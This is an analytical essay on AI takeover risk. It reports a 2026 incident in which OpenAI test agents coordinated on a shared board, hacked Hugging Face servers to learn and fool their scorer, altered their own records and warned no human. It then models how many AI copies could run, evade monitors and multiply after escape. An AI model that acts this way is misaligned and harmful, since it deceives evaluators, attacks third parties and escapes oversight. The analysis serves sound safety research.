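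On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal service, so it left a request for help there. Within a few hours, over 50 agents had joined in and sent more than a thousand messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

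Other agents had organised themselves before the July incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run left a note on 12 May asking whether any other agent had a file it needed, and others soon began leaving notes too. OpenAI accidentally erased this message board in early July while repairing the service after an outage. The research model had been in training while the board existed, and the training sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to collaborate, so the July agents had some relevant practice before they organised themselves without permission. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of exercises in which it had deliberately taught models to share work with other agents.

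### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR's investigation found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. They spent most of the following days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

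The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting login details or shared infrastructure | 66 |
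| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. But the agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in either account suggests that any of them aimed to take over the world, or even OpenAI.

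An agent could have passed on the first day by submitting the flag it had generated, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only whether the flag was correct. OpenAI wrote that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Some agents found working login details for Hugging Face on 10 July, and the next day agents began running their own commands on its servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period quickly joined the attack. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

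### One coordinator and hundreds of workers

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to PHASEONE[big], which began handing out work.

PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. It had a lot of influence, but it did not command all the agents. Other agents gave out most of the assignments, and different agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. PHASEONE[big] stopped paying attention to the attack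 when it turned up nothing useful for its own plans.

Agents settled into specialised roles. Some searched for login details, some developed attacks, and some recruited volunteers for experiments. They also made rules for sharing resources. An agent could post "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone, or "VETO" to block a plan. Some files had an "owner", and only the owner was supposed to change them.

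In one case these rules worked rather well. A shared file had disappeared, and its owner wasn't answering. Another agent had a backup but was reluctant to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what an agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and waited for a veto. None came, so it uploaded the backup. When the owner returned, it thanked the agent for taking over.

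At other times the rules failed. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Agents overwrote each other's work despite a hold, and some ignored requests to pause. One accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. After that, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures so that readers could check who had sent a message. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

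The agents were also bad at some of their research. They tried for days to work out why their computers occasionally reset. One agent claimed, on very little evidence, that the resets came at regular intervals and told a team to prepare for the next one, but it did not happen at the predicted time. Even so, METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of the same ability could not have, however long it ran.

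### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could help the group only if an agent was willing to ruin its own chance of passing. In one, a coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath", and the volunteer agreed. In another, an agent agreed to take part but tried to delay for two hours. A second agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent reasoned that its gut was telling it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it apparently went through with the experiment.

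Many of the agents that volunteered for this apparent self-sacrifice had little to lose. An agent that had already seen the generated flag believed the scorer would fail it whatever it did, and other agents called it "poisoned". Recruiters looked for volunteers that were poisoned or almost out of computing budget. One agent that still had a large budget concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one of these experiments prepared to run it on itself, then decided the risk to its own task was too great and cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting its work.

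Other behaviour is harder to explain by self-interest. Agents freely shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some left notes for others when their runs were about to end. METR saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing. An agent with a purely indexical goal, such as passing its own task, would have no reason to help once it could gain nothing in return.

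The agents did not necessarily share a deeper goal. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings, so they may have treated a message from another agent as an instruction. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation. This behaviour is more like obedience than loyalty, but the investigation was not designed to distinguish between the two.

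### Few refused and none told a human

The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Another kept using its stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, because of the ethical risk.

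The agents' scruples were sometimes selective. During the attack, one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access. It asked the board for consent, and another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person. The first agent obeyed, and both continued the hack.

The investigators searched all their transcripts, the records of what each agent did and wrote, for any agent that thought of warning people. They found between three and six, none of which warned anyone. Some said it was not their task, and others saw no way to reach a human and didn't look for one.

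Agents also altered small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. This is worrying because people rely on such records to find out what an agent has done. But in the cases the investigators saw, the alterations were obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer and rarely about hiding from people.

### How reliable is the investigation?

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first visit they had only a small selection of transcripts, but by the end they had about 1,300 and a copy of the main message board. To check how complete these records were, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They succeeded for 99, so they probably had records from nearly every agent that used the board between 7 and 13 July.

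The investigators could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make the group look better organised or better intentioned than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

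The message count is much more reliable than the table of motives, because a simple search can count messages, whereas an unreliable AI made most of the judgements about why agents joined the attack. The main finding about motive is still fairly safe, because it rests on what many agents stated plainly as well as on the table.

OpenAI also had some control over the investigation. It set the dates, agreed the list of questions and could remove any non-public information. The investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave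 the agents.

The investigators did not examine three questions that matter a great deal for takeover: whether this behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also did not study what happened after 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model used material that earlier agents had left behind to gain administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel considers this even more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes the whole episode as three secret AI civilisations, each rising from the remains of the last.

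### More than halfway to takeover?

Cotra, who had argued in 2022 that ordinary training could lead to takeover, was shocked by what she and her colleagues found. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. Soon after the investigation came out, she wrote that the agents' behavior seemed to her more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a complete takeover by AI. That earlier cheating typically involved a single agent editing a test so that it would pass, or looking at an answer file. In this incident, over a thousand agents worked together for days on projects that outlasted individual members.

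Cotra thinks that another jump of this size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company, and that a takeover could plausibly grow from there. The jump she describes includes changes in the number of agents, how well they cooperate, how ambitious their goals are, how far ahead they plan and how much they deceive people, but these did not all grow equally. The number of agents went from one to over a thousand, while the goal was still to pass a test. Cotra also says that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game. So "over halfway" reasonably expresses alarm at how fast things changed, but it is not a measurement, and the part still missing includes the motive for taking over.

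Critics think this kind of talk misdescribes what happened. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. The computer scientist Vishal Misra said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. Ortutay's *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports this view alongside Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident and that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility.

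The critics are right about the security. OpenAI says it was not running its existing system for monitoring agents' reasoning on these tests, and that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses for its public products. Staff had also missed chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised board, but were advised that they did not need to stop the run.

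Poor security let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. Misra's remark is accurate but not reassuring. OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and they knew that they were disobeying. It had also unintentionally trained them to look for forbidden shortcuts, because some agents earned rewards by cheating. That is enough to make them misaligned, whether or not they were rebelling. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

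Mollick (2026), in *Agency and Agents*, considers the incident the most important evidence that AI systems no longer always wait for a person to decide what work they should do. This more modest conclusion seems right, and accepting it requires no view about takeover.

### What the incident shows about the five premises

The incident gives some support to the premise that AI systems have goals for which power is useful. The agents had hundreds of different tasks, yet most of them looked for access, login details and information that might be useful later, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Their situation also fits the earlier calculation about when an AI should fight. An agent with an impossible task expected to get nothing by following the rules, so any chance of cheating successfully was worth taking, even though its goal was modest. But a passing score would have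 satisfied it completely, and fooling the scorer was a much easier way to get one than taking over the world.

The incident gives much less support to the premise about copying and self-improvement. The agents reached computers outside OpenAI and used them to store files and launch attacks, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents' weights kept running on OpenAI's machines. A copy elsewhere could not have passed the test for them. The agents became more capable as a group by building tools and passing on notes, but their weights did not change.

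The incident shows most clearly that large numbers of agents can find each other, divide up work and keep going for days, even though nobody asked them to and they had different tasks. It is also evidence against the hope that some member of a large conspiracy would quickly give it away. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.1% chance of telling a human, the chance of at least one doing so would have been about 70%. None did, as one would expect if copies of the same model tend to make the same choice.

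However, cooperation was unusually easy here. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, they could talk freely, and a single trick for fooling the scorer would have helped every one of them. They never had to divide up anything they each wanted for themselves. Also, the figure of over 90% who joined the attack covers only agents already using the board. Most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used it, and nobody knows how many would have joined if they had found it.

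The agents recruited no copies beyond those OpenAI had started, and they had no control over how long they ran. Early on 12 July, many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down. Activity on the board fell sharply afterwards.

The incident barely tested whether AI systems could overcome human resistance, because for most of it nobody was resisting. When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, one agent that was still running interpreted the resulting error as a sign of overload and decided to wait. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. By 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the research model, but it had missed a related version, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

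## How many copies would exist at first

The number of copies can mean how many a developer could run, how many it actually runs, or how many are free to act against it. In its July 2026 security test, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, though its chips could have run many more, and about 1,200 of those agents found the message board. Most published estimates are of how many copies a developer could run. The number free to act matters most for takeover, and it might be very small even if the developer could run hundreds of millions.

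### Where "several hundred million" comes from

Suppose training a model took C arithmetic operations in total, and one copy needs r operations a second to run. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the same amount of computing would run

N = C / (r × 31,500,000)

copies for a year.

In his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The same amount of computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, so the company that trained the system could run about 317 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

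The arithmetic is right, but it depends on several assumptions:

- Training a human-level AI takes 10^30 operations. Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Cotra, and this figure is about ten times the report's central estimate of the computing available for training in 2036.
- One copy needs 10^14 operations a second. This is a tenth of the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, the count falls to 32 million.
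- A copy running at that cost does about as much work as a person.
- The company uses as much computing to run this one model as it used to train it.

The formula also gives years of running time, not the number of copies running at once. The two numbers are equal only if training took a year. If it took 100 days, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

The assumption about training matters most for a human-level AI that arrives soon, because 10^30 operations is far more than any company can manage today. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. One H100 can in theory perform 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If all of OpenAI's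 chips ran at 40% of that speed, they would need about 23 years to perform 10^30 operations. An AI that reached human level in the next year or two would therefore have been trained with far fewer operations than Karnofsky assumed.

It is simpler to estimate the number of copies of such an AI from the chips available to run it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips were rated at a total of about 3.4 × 10^21 operations a second. Chips run models at much less than their rated speed, and Epoch AI assumed in October 2025 that OpenAI gets 5% to 30% of it. Using Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy needs, that is enough to run between 1.7 million and 10 million copies at once, with nothing left over for customers or research. If OpenAI's computing power quadruples in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, the range becomes roughly 7 million to 41 million. These numbers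 are still huge, but they are comparable to the population of a country rather than a sizeable share of humanity.

### If human-level work takes a lot of thinking

All these figures assume that a human-level AI takes little compute to run. The philosopher Toby Ord questions this in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers used to make models more capable mainly by training larger ones on more data. Since OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, they have also let models think for longer about each problem, which uses more inference compute. If the first human-level AI gets its ability this way and needs 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

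Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a revised version of the essay, that the company could instead run the same number of copies at a hundredth of the speed. With 100 times as much thinking, an AI that would otherwise work at Amodei's 10 to 100 times human speed would slow to between a tenth of human speed and human speed. The copies would do the same amount of work per day either way, but a slow AI would be at a serious disadvantage in any contest where people could react before it finished planning.

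More thinking can also reduce the number of chips a company has to begin with, because it can substitute for training. Forethought gives a rule of thumb for the trade-off:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so thinking 100 times as much is two orders of magnitude. That can replace 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25, of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. A company that would otherwise need 10^30 operations could reach the same ability with about 4 × 10^28. It would get there sooner, but under the formula, it would have only a twenty-fifth of the computing for running copies, and each copy would need 100 times as much. The number of copies would fall by a factor of about 2,500, from 317 million to 126,000.

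This count is somewhat too low, because a smaller training run usually produces a smaller model, which needs less computing per word. Under the standard recipe, a company that trains with 25 times less computing makes the model about five times smaller, which brings the count back up to about 630,000. The table repeats the calculation for an AI that needs 10,000 times as much thinking.

| Thinking per task | Copies with a training run of 10^30 | Copies with a smaller training run | Copies with a smaller run and a cheaper model |
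|---|---|---|---|
| As Karnofsky assumed | 317 million | 317 million | 317 million |
| 100 times as much | 3.2 million | 126,000 | 630,000 |
| 10,000 times as much | 32,000 | 50 | 1,300 |

The bottom row is an extreme case. Ord says that the gains from extra thinking often level off after a few orders of magnitude, in which case no amount of thinking would make up for such a small training run. The figure of 0.7 is a rough midpoint of the range that studies of the trade-off suggest, 0.5 to 1. A company could also pay for 1,000 times the usual thinking on a hard maths problem and no extra on an email, so the average cost of a copy doing a whole job might rise much less than the cost of its hardest tasks.

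Still, the table shows that the original estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If the AI does more thinking per task and the training run is smaller, each of which is plausible on its own, the estimate falls from several hundred million copies to fewer than a million.

### Could an AI cost more than a person?

Ord thinks there might be a period when human-level AI exists but costs more than the people it could replace. Its developer would then have little reason to run many copies, and could not use profits from those copies to rent chips for more of them.

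Ord estimates the hourly cost of AI agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a METR chart of what various models cost to run on software tasks of different lengths. He divides each model's cost by the time a human engineer, at $120 an hour, would need for the same task. The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their most economical, but much more near the limits of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, and it failed half of them.

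Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on the older o1, so they may be several times too high. The chart shows how large a budget per task a model needs to handle tasks of a given length. But a larger budget also helps the model succeed at even longer tasks, so dividing the whole budget by the shorter length overstates the hourly rate. The models are also more than a year old. Still, the chart makes it plausible that an AI could be cheap at most work and very expensive at the hardest work it can do. A takeover would presumably involve a lot of the hardest work.

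### How long would the shortage last?

One reply to Ord is that developers have far more chips than a single training run uses. According to Epoch AI, a company with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and research and development, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a company's final run takes a tenth of its computing for the year, the company could run ten times as many copies as the basic formula suggests.

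The developer could also rent more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But a developer with a tenth of the world's supply could get at most ten times as much this way, even if it outbid everyone else. Extra chips could make up for a running cost 100 times higher, but not 10,000 times higher.

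A better reply is that costs are falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a response to Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. For example, in April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a set of hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds. Developers can also cut costs by training a small model to imitate a large one, and chips get cheaper.

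If costs fell tenfold each year, an AI that was 100 times too expensive would become affordable in two years. If they fell fivefold each year, it would take almost three. An AI that was 10,000 times too expensive would take between four and six years. Epoch AI cautions that small models that imitate large ones tend to be brittle and do particularly well on benchmarks, and that there is probably a size below which no model can be a good general agent. So the cost of reliable human-level work might fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

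Ord and his critics also disagree about how much extra thinking future models will need. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will come with much longer thinking. Epoch AI replies that he estimated these ratios from a few points on OpenAI's charts, including one chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that better training methods could change them a lot. Some forecasters accept that running costs will rise but expect them to stay below human wages, because the models will also do longer and more valuable tasks.

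Ord's argument therefore gives more reason to expect a delay than a permanent limit. But a delay of two or three years could be very valuable. Researchers could study human-level systems while there were still few enough copies to watch closely, and governments could see what the systems were able to do before millions of them were at work.

### Why published counts disagree

Published counts differ by factors of thousands, partly because they are counting different things.

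Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could deploy 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that its models could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The figure combines two approaches, both of which start from an estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. The first compares that output with human thinking. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 would match 80 million people. The second accounts for GPT-5 using more tokens than a person to do the same job. On METR's software tasks, it needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million people.

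Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing power by an estimate for the human brain, 10^15 operations a second. This gave only about 100,000 workers on the same chips, a seventieth of the main estimate. The token figures seem a better guide because they come from work that models have done, whereas nobody knows how much computing a brain does. They imply that GPT-5 needed between 3 × 10^12 and 2 × 10^14 operations a second to keep up with an engineer, so Karnofsky's 10^14 was a reasonable guess for tasks within a model's ability. They don't show how much computing would be needed for tasks that GPT-5 could not do.

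*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects the number of copies in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically during 2027. The leading company would run 300,000 copies as AI researchers at the start of that year and 600,000 by the end. They would use only 6% of the company's chips, because more AI researchers would be of little use without chips for their experiments. At first, the copies would think about 20 times as fast as people.

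| AI system | Chips | What the estimate counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human-level AI, around 2036 | As much computing as its training took | Copies running for a year | About 300 million |
| GPT-5 in 2025 | All those OpenAI used to run its models | Eight-hour workers, converted from tokens | 7 million |
| GPT-5 in 2025 | All those OpenAI used to run its models | Human brains, converted from operations | 100,000 |
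| AI researchers in 2027 | 6% of the leading company's | Copies thinking much faster than people | 300,000–600,000 |

Any single estimate of the first population of human-level AIs depends mostly on a guess about how much computing each copy needs to run. In one set of calculations from 2024, a training run in 2030 uses about 2 × 10^29 operations. The developer could then run only about 8,000 copies if the computing needed for each token rises in proportion to the computing used in training. It could run 22 million if a copy needs as much computing as a human brain, and 6 billion if each token needs no more than it did for GPT-4.

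### From copies to workers

A copy that works ten times as fast as a person, day and night, is worth more than one employee. A copy that makes constant mistakes may be worth less than none. A rough conversion is

human equivalents = copies × speed × (weekly hours ÷ 40) × share of work that is usable

Dean's 300,000 copies, running at 20 times human speed, could work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour job. If all their work were usable, they would do the work of about 25 million people.

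This estimate is too high because thinking is only part of most jobs. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, including two hours of waiting for a program to run. An AI that thinks 20 times as fast does the eight hours of thinking in 24 minutes, but it still has to wait two hours for the program. It finishes in 2.4 hours, about four times as fast as the person. That reduces the estimate from 25 million people to about 5 million. An AI that has to wait for deliveries, laboratory results or replies from people would lose even more of its advantage, unless it had other work to do in the meantime.

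Reliability is harder to put into the formula. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of getting each step of a job right. If it notices its mistakes and can try again, each step takes 1.25 attempts on average, and the AI loses only a fifth of its output. If it doesn't notice them, nearly every long job contains an error, and running more copies produces more bad work. An AI trying to avoid detection could not always try again, because a mistake might reveal its plan.

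A developer can to some extent choose between many slow copies and a few fast ones. By Dean's calculations, 1,000 of the specialised chips expected in 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies would do only about a fifteenth as much work in total, because the chips have to read the whole model from memory for every round of tokens, and far fewer copies would share each reading. But 1,000 copies running 30 times as fast could be more dangerous than the 440,000 slow ones if a takeover plan depended on secrecy or quick decisions.

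### How many copies does a company actually run?

Even when companies have room for more human-level copies, they run them only if someone wants the work done. Most of GPT-5's 19 trillion tokens a day went to answering users, who sent ChatGPT around 4 billion messages daily. Counting these tokens as 7 million workers is reasonable for measuring economic output, but most of these "workers" are brief conversations that have no information about each other. A copy that runs for two minutes to improve a cover letter has little opportunity to conspire with other copies.

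Agents that do longer tasks are more relevant. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. At that ratio, the agents at a company with 5,000 employees would work as many hours as 30,000 people. This figure excludes agents that run without an employee interacting with them and agents working for customers, but it is far below the millions of copies a large developer's chips could run.

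People's limited attention seems to be one reason companies don't run more agents. Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in sessions with Claude happen because an agent is waiting for a person. But this limits only the number of agents that people supervise. A company could run many more by letting them work without waiting for approval, and it would have a commercial reason to. Wilmers and colleagues report that employees already spend time building tools to monitor their agents, because they can't read all the output.

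Outsiders mostly have to guess how many agents a company runs and what they are doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators check them. Such figures would help more in judging the risk of takeover than another estimate of how many copies could run on the available chips.

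### How many copies are free to act?

Besides a chip to run on, a copy acting against its developer needs tools that can affect something important, enough time to use them, and a way to avoid the people and programs watching it. Each of these further requirements reduces the number of copies that could do this.

Suppose a company runs 3 million copies. If 95% are answering customers' questions, the other 150,000 are working as agents with useful tools. If monitoring and restricted permissions would stop 99% of those agents from doing something harmful, 1,500 could still do it. And if each could spend only 2% of its time on a secret project before someone noticed that its real work was late, together they would do the work of 30 full-time copies. I made these percentages up, but any similar set of restrictions would reduce the work millions of copies could secretly do to that of a small team.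 They would do even less if some of the copies didn't want to take part.

Monitoring can be useful even if it is partial. Dean guesses that a leading company would use 2% to 4% of its computing for monitoring, with a cheaper model checking about half of what the other models read and write. If each incriminating message had a 50% chance of being checked, the chance that ten such messages would all escape would be about 1 in 1,000. That assumes the monitor recognises the incriminating messages it reads. The monitor would do much worse if the copies disguised their messages or if it shared their goals.

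The number of free copies could also rise suddenly, because the same safeguards apply to every copy. If an agent switched off the monitoring in the example, and this also removed the restrictions on permissions, the number able to act would jump from 1,500 to 150,000 with no added chips. OpenAI's usual monitoring was not running when hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A company estimating how many copies could act against it should therefore count those that would be free if its best safeguard failed.

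The danger from a few free copies also depends on why there are so few. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers a world where people, out of caution, let human-level AI use only a tiny share of the available chips. An escaped copy would find plenty of computers to rent or break into, and little competition for them. In the world Ord describes, there are few copies because each one needs so many chips, and an escaped copy would struggle to pay for the chips to run even one more. Fifty equally capable copies with the same goals could therefore be a serious threat in Karnofsky's world but a manageable one in Ord's.

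## How a few copies could become many

Karnofsky thinks a world with only a few human-level AIs might be more dangerous than a world full of them. He cites Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", where the tinder is computer chips. If people cautiously let human-level AI use only a small share of the world's chips, anyone who could buy or rent the rest could start many copies. One escaped copy might take over enough servers to run a few more, find human helpers, earn money and rent more servers.

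The chips would already be in use for weaker AI systems and other computing, so escaped copies would have to outbid the existing customers or steal from them. Outbidding them might be easy for an AI whose work was worth far more than what the chips were doing before. A bigger problem for Karnofsky's argument is that people who had managed to restrict human-level AI worldwide could probably restrict chip rentals too. In an online debate about this, one researcher thought that cutting off escaped AIs completely could be much harder than slowing down AI companies, and guessed that having capable AIs at large would make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work.

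### A simple model of growth

Suppose each copy adds new copies at a rate b, and people shut copies down at a rate d per copy. If b is 1 a week and d is 0.5 a week, a group of 100 copies at first gains about 100 a week and loses about 50. A group that starts with n copies will have, on average,

N(t) = n × e^((b − d)t)

copies after a time t. It doubles every 0.69/(b − d), which is about ten days in this example.

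Starting with only a few copies offers little protection once the population is growing. Ten copies would need about 20 doublings to reach 10 million, and a thousand would need about 13. If the population doubles every month, starting with 100 times as many copies saves less than seven months.

But a small group might die out before it gets going. Let x be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. Either people shut the copy down before it adds another, which has probability d/(b + d), or it adds another first, which has probability b/(b + d). After that there are two copies, and both of their lines have to disappear. So

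x = d/(b + d) + b/(b + d) × x²

This equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = d/b. If people shut copies down at least as fast as copies add new ones, the group is certain to die out. Otherwise, the chance that it dies out is d/b if it starts with one copy and (d/b)^n if it starts with n copies, as long as what happens to one copy doesn't affect the others.

| Shutdowns per new copy (d/b) | Chance that 1 copy's line dies out | Chance that 10 copies die out | Chance that 50 copies die out |
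|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When copying only just outpaces shutdowns, the outcome therefore depends heavily on the starting number and on small changes in the effort to remove copies. If people raise the shutdown rate by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, the chance of eliminating 50 copies rises from 0.5% to 61%. If any survived, their number would also grow ten times more slowly. If each copy makes one new copy a week, going from 10 copies to 10 million would take more than 26 years at the higher shutdown rate and less than three at the lower one.

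### Shared weaknesses and scarce chips

The formula treats copies as independent, which is why fifty copies look almost impossible to eliminate when d/b is 0.9. But copies with the same weights would probably make the same mistakes, and nobody would know the true rates in advance. Suppose d/b is the same for every copy and is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1. The chance of all the copies dying out would then be about 50%, whether there were fifty or 5,000 to begin with.

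A single discovery might also remove every copy at once, for example if investigators noticed a behavior that all the copies shared. Suppose the chance of this is 5% a month. A group that starts with ten copies and doubles every month needs 20 months to reach 10 million, and has a 36% chance of reaching that size before such a discovery. If it doubles only every two months, its chance falls to 13%. Starting with 1,000 copies would raise the slower group's chance to 26%, so growing twice as fast would help it more than starting with 100 times as many copies.

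Copies could make themselves less vulnerable by splitting into groups that behave differently. Insurgent networks have often survived this way for a long time, even when governments spent heavily on fighting them. But the groups would find it harder to work together, and easy cooperation is one of the main advantages of identical copies.

New copies also need chips, so b falls as the supply runs out. In the simplest version, it falls in proportion to the share of obtainable chips that the copies already use. The population stops growing when new copies only just replace the ones people shut down, at

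N = K × (1 − d/b)

where K is the number of copies that all the obtainable chips could run, and b is the rate at the start. If K is 100,000 and d/b is 0.9, the population levels off at 10,000. It never comes close to 10 million, however long it lasts.

A large population would also be easier to notice. Running ten million copies at $1 an hour each would cost $240 million a day, and somebody would have to receive that money. The shutdown rate would probably rise with the population, which would further lower the limit on its size.

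### Growing outside an AI company

Escaped copies have to earn enough to cover their running costs. If a copy costs $2 an hour to run and earns $3, the profit from two copies is enough to rent computing power for a third. If each copy earns only $1.90, the number of copies shrinks even if nobody is looking for them.

AI agents have so far done badly at earning money unaided, though there is little evidence. Wiblin (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs. In another experiment, by a company called Andon Labs, an AI managing a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days. These agents could not have earned enough honestly to pay for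 a second copy. But four days is not long to start a business, Anthropic has released better models since, and a human-level AI would by definition do much better.

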